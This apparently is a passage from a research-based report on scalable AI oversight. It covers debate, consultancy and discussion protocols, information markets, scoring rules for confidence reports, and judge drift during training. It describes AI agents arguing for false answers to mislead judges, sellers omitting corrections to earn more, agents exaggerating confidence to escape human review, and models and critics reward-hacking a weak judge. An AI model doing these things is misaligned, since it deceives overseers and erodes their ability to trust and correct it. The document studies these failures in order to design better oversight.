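where p₁ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and p₀ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the agent has argued for that. If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is 0.29 in natural logarithms, or 0.415 bits. The two probabilities can add up to more than one because they come from separate conversations. For the judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the difference is zero.

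The measure also allows a rough prediction of what happens when the agent adapts. In one version of the paper's model of behaviour, the odds that the agent argues for the truth are p₁ to p₀. An agent facing the judge in the example would then be truthful 57% of the time. An agent facing the judge who believes everything would be truthful half the time, and that judge's answers would carry zero bits.

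Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared four protocols on 100 school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3.

| Protocol | What the judge gets | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question and both answers | 1.24 |
| Propaganda | One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
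| Consultancy | A conversation with an agent arguing for one answer | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | Arguments for both answers | 1.37 to 1.42 |

These figures use the Brier score instead of logarithms, which simplifies the formula to 2(p₁ − p₀), with a range of −2 to 2. The judge alone gave the true answer an average probability of 0.81, and the best version of debate raised this to 0.86, a small gain in a small experiment with models from 2024. The drop for consultancy is much larger. Being able to question the agent made this judge easier to mislead. All the results depend on the assumption that a model told to argue for a wrong answer behaves like one that has its own reasons to deceive.

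The agent score difference has a true zero, where the agent gets the same reward for lying as for honesty, but it is measured in units of reward, not information. The ratio between two scores also depends on the scoring rule. A judge with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 gets the same score as one with 0.4 and 0.3 in the logarithmic version, but twice the score in the Brier version.

The measure extends to some other output types. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest replacing true and false with a value for each possible answer. This suits a reward model, which already gives every answer a reward. Rankings are harder, because a list of ten changes can be wrong in many ways, each with its own score difference, and somebody has to weight them. Even for yes/no questions, an average can hide a rare case in which lying scores much higher than telling the truth, so the researchers propose looking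 at the worst cases too.

### Later comparisons of protocols

Debate has a mixed record in newer experiments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. One model wrote an answer and defended it, and in debate a critic could agree or disagree. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs, compared with hearing only the defence, and made no measurable difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

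Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a buyer can test both conditions before paying for a critic. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit at a lower cost.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that debate helped a judge least of the assisted protocols. They selected 620 expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. The judge was right 19.6% of the time without help, 49.2% after a debate, 57.0% after reading two independent arguments, and 62.1% after the models had discussed the question and could change their minds. The advantage of discussion over debate was largest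 for the weakest judges, while stronger judges did better after debate.

The discussion result is close to that of a judge who believes everything. The two models ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. Always following the better model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are mostly honest, so the 62.1% doesn't measure how well the protocol would work with models that gain from misleading the judge.

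People may benefit from debate more reliably than weak AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had 507 people judge claims about little-known technologies across five experiments. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single consultant left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after), though that group started higher and so had less room to improve. When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

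Bits would be a misleading measure of the human result. The debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but if errors were symmetric, it would have reduced the information in each answer from 0.022 bits to 0.017. The earlier answers would carry more information because someone who knew the error rates could reverse them.

Consultancy's weakness may come from what the consultant leaves out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which human consultants caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result.

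### Paying for a change of mind

When nobody can establish the truth later, a buyer may have to pay for information according to how much it seems to help. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, show how this can reward a seller for leaving out a correction. Their numerical example could describe a buyer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a code change contains a security hole. Learning that the change edits the login code raises this to 40%, and also learning that the security team wrote the edit lowers it to 20%. The seller knows both facts.

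The paper gives the buyer's gains as 2 bits (log 0.4 − log 0.1) and 1 bit (log 0.2 − log 0.1), which are the gains if there is a hole. The paper's own definition of value requires weighting both outcomes by the buyer's new belief, which gives the smaller figures in the table. The last column weights the outcomes by the 20% that the full context supports.

| What the seller reveals | Buyer's probability | Gain as the buyer sees it | Gain in light of both facts |
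|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Only the login edit | 40% | 0.449 bits | −0.068 bits |
| Both facts | 20% | 0.064 bits | 0.064 bits |

A seller who is paid for the immediate update earns seven times as much by omitting the correction. The buyer pays for 0.449 bits and ends up with a worse forecast than before. Everything the seller says is true, so checking the statement would not reveal the problem.

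A suspicious buyer could partly protect themselves. In the paper's example, knowing that the security team did not write the edit would raise the probability to 50%, and a seller would be glad to reveal that. A buyer who knows that the seller knows who wrote the edit can therefore infer from the seller's silence that the security team did. But this works only if the buyer knows which question the seller has avoided.

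#### Recursive inspection

An earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, lets an AI agent read information on the buyer's behalf before deciding whether to buy it. The buyer no longer has to buy information unseen, but the agent can still miss a correction. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh let the agent go back to the market for information about the offers. Another agent can do the same for those new offers, and so on to a fixed depth.

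The agents must keep the information they buy and use it in all the earlier decisions. Suppose a buyer choosing a meal learns that raw legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. At the next level, a seller offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer uses this fact only to decide which warnings to buy and then forgets it, rice is the safest choice, but a buyer who remembers it can eat boiled legumes.

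The paper proves that, for a buyer who updates correctly, the expected payoff of this procedure before seeing any offers is at least as high as that of any other procedure in which each decision relies only on purchased information and the offers still available. The proof takes the process that generates the offers as given. It doesn't guarantee that any seller will offer the missing correction, or that the final decision is the best one given everything the sellers know.

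For training AI systems, the paper proposes a different mechanism, in which copies of a model take turns adding information. Once they stop, a human evaluator uses everything they have revealed to estimate how much each contribution improved the decision. In the security example, if one copy revealed only the login edit and another then supplied the correction, the first would receive −0.068 bits and the second 0.132 bits. In equilibrium, the first copy gives information that no later copy can gain by challenging, and the others stay silent.

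This can still suppress the truth. Suppose one copy knows a fact that would improve the decision by 1, but another copy can cast doubt on it at little cost, and answering the doubt costs 100. The first copy won't reveal the fact, because defending it costs too much. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss never exceeds some measure of the cost of defence, but they haven't yet. They have built a working market server, but the paper doesn't test whether AI sellers behave as the theory predicts. The payments also depend on the evaluator's final opinion, which isn't ground truth, so they measure claimed information rather than verified information.

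### Reports that also earn permission

Proper scoring rules make honesty the best strategy for an agent that cares only about its score. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026) proves this for one family of rules and explicitly excludes agents with other incentives. But an AI agent's confidence report often also determines whether it may act without human review. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies the case where the agent also values that permission.

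Suppose the agent believes its action will succeed with probability p and reports r. The overseer approves with probability q(r). Under the Brier score, the agent chooses r to maximise

k q(r) − (r − p)²

where k is the value of approval relative to the weight the agent puts on accuracy. If q is affine, meaning that its graph is a straight line, every agent exaggerates by the same amount (except where the report would exceed 1). With q(r) = r and k = 0.09, each report is 0.045 too high, and the overseer can subtract this. But a straight line can't approve everyone above a threshold and nobody below it. Any rule that does must bend or jump, and the exaggeration then varies with the agent's belief. Agents with different beliefs send the same report, so no correction can recover what each of them believed.

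Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the overseer's best rule is never affine, as long as approval isn't valuable enough to make even the most extreme exaggeration worthwhile for an agent at the threshold. An overseer who wants to sort agents well therefore gives them a reason to misreport.

The overseer can still sort agents perfectly by setting a higher bar. In the paper's example, an action is worth approving if it succeeds at least 40% of the time, and k is 0.09. An agent will exaggerate by up to 0.3 to get approval, because 0.3² = 0.09.

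| Agent's belief | Report if the bar is 0.4 | Report if the bar is 0.7 | Worth approving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4, approved | 0.2, rejected | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5, approved | 0.7, approved | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.8, approved | 0.8, approved | Yes |

With the bar at 0.7, exactly the agents worth approving reach it. The chance of approval can also rise gradually, either in a straight line from zero at a report of 0.55 to one at 0.7, or along the curve (r − 0.4)²/0.09 between 0.4 and 0.7, where r is the report. A rule under which the chance of approval never falls as the report rises sorts perfectly if and only if it stays on or below that curve up to 0.7 and reaches certainty there. If the rule has to climb slightly too slowly to meet this condition, the loss is small and grows with the cube of the shortfall.

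Exaggerated reports lose some information. If agents' beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each honest report provides 0.279 bits about whether the action will succeed. With the bar at 0.7, each exaggerated report provides 0.272 bits to a reader who knows about the exaggeration and 0.250 bits to one who takes it at face value. An overseer who only approves or rejects loses nothing. A clinician who acts on the number, or an insurer who uses it to set a premium, would need the corrected belief.

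Under the Brier score, this solution has little room to work when the stakes are high. At L = 20, a code change is worth shipping only if it has at least a 95.2% chance of being sound, so an agent at that threshold can exaggerate by at most 0.048. A suitable bar then exists only if k is no more than 0.0023. If k were still 0.09, the overseer could sort correctly only by approving a random 2.5% or so of the agents that deserve approval. Under the logarithmic score, a suitable bar always exists because the penalty for claiming certainty has no limit, but with L = 20 and k = 0.09 it would be at about 99.7%.

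To set the bar, the overseer needs to know k but not how common good and bad actions are. For an AI agent, k depends on the agent's training and may change when the developer retrains it.

### Error rates go out of date

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measures how a judge's accuracy changes as the model it judges is trained. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. They used the known correct answers only to measure results.

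Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to the truth during training. The model's rewards rose while its accuracy on new problems fell. Since the judge hadn't changed, the decline came from changes in the answers it was judging. An accuracy score measured before training would have been correct at the time but too high later.

The Matthews correlation coefficient measured the judge's performance. For yes/no verdicts, it equals the correlation r that determines how many ground-truth labels a report saves. If r fell from 0.8 to 0.4, for example, the saving factor would fall from 2.78 to 1.19, and a thousand verdicts would only slightly reduce the number of labels a developer has to buy.

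Training a critic alongside the model kept the judge's performance stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when rewards came from the correct answers. Staying near that peak was the critic's main benefit, because a developer without ground truth can't tell when to stop training. The method took more training steps and needed a word limit on critiques, because without one the critic learned to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

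A judge's initial accuracy may matter less than how fast it declines during training. Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge with a rebuttal started out performing worse than a stronger judge without one, but its performance declined at about the same rate, and the model trained with it ended up almost as accurate. Letting the judge compare two solutions, instead of judging one at a time, made its errors grow faster. A comparison can therefore use fewer resources per bit on a fixed test set and still be a worse source of rewards. These results are for mathematics, where a correct answer is easy to define, and the researchers don't know whether they apply to tasks where it isn't.

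Error rates can also go out of date when a developer replaces the overseen system with a stronger one that never trained against the judge. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which the overseer's success rate fell in all four oversight games as the overseen system became stronger.

Validation then becomes a recurring cost. If the developer needs only 1,000 verdicts before the next update to the coding system, the 200-case test described earlier doubles the price of a bit. If each update requires a new test, continuing to buy verdicts over the years won't lower that price. The developer would need to use more verdicts between updates or find a cheaper test.
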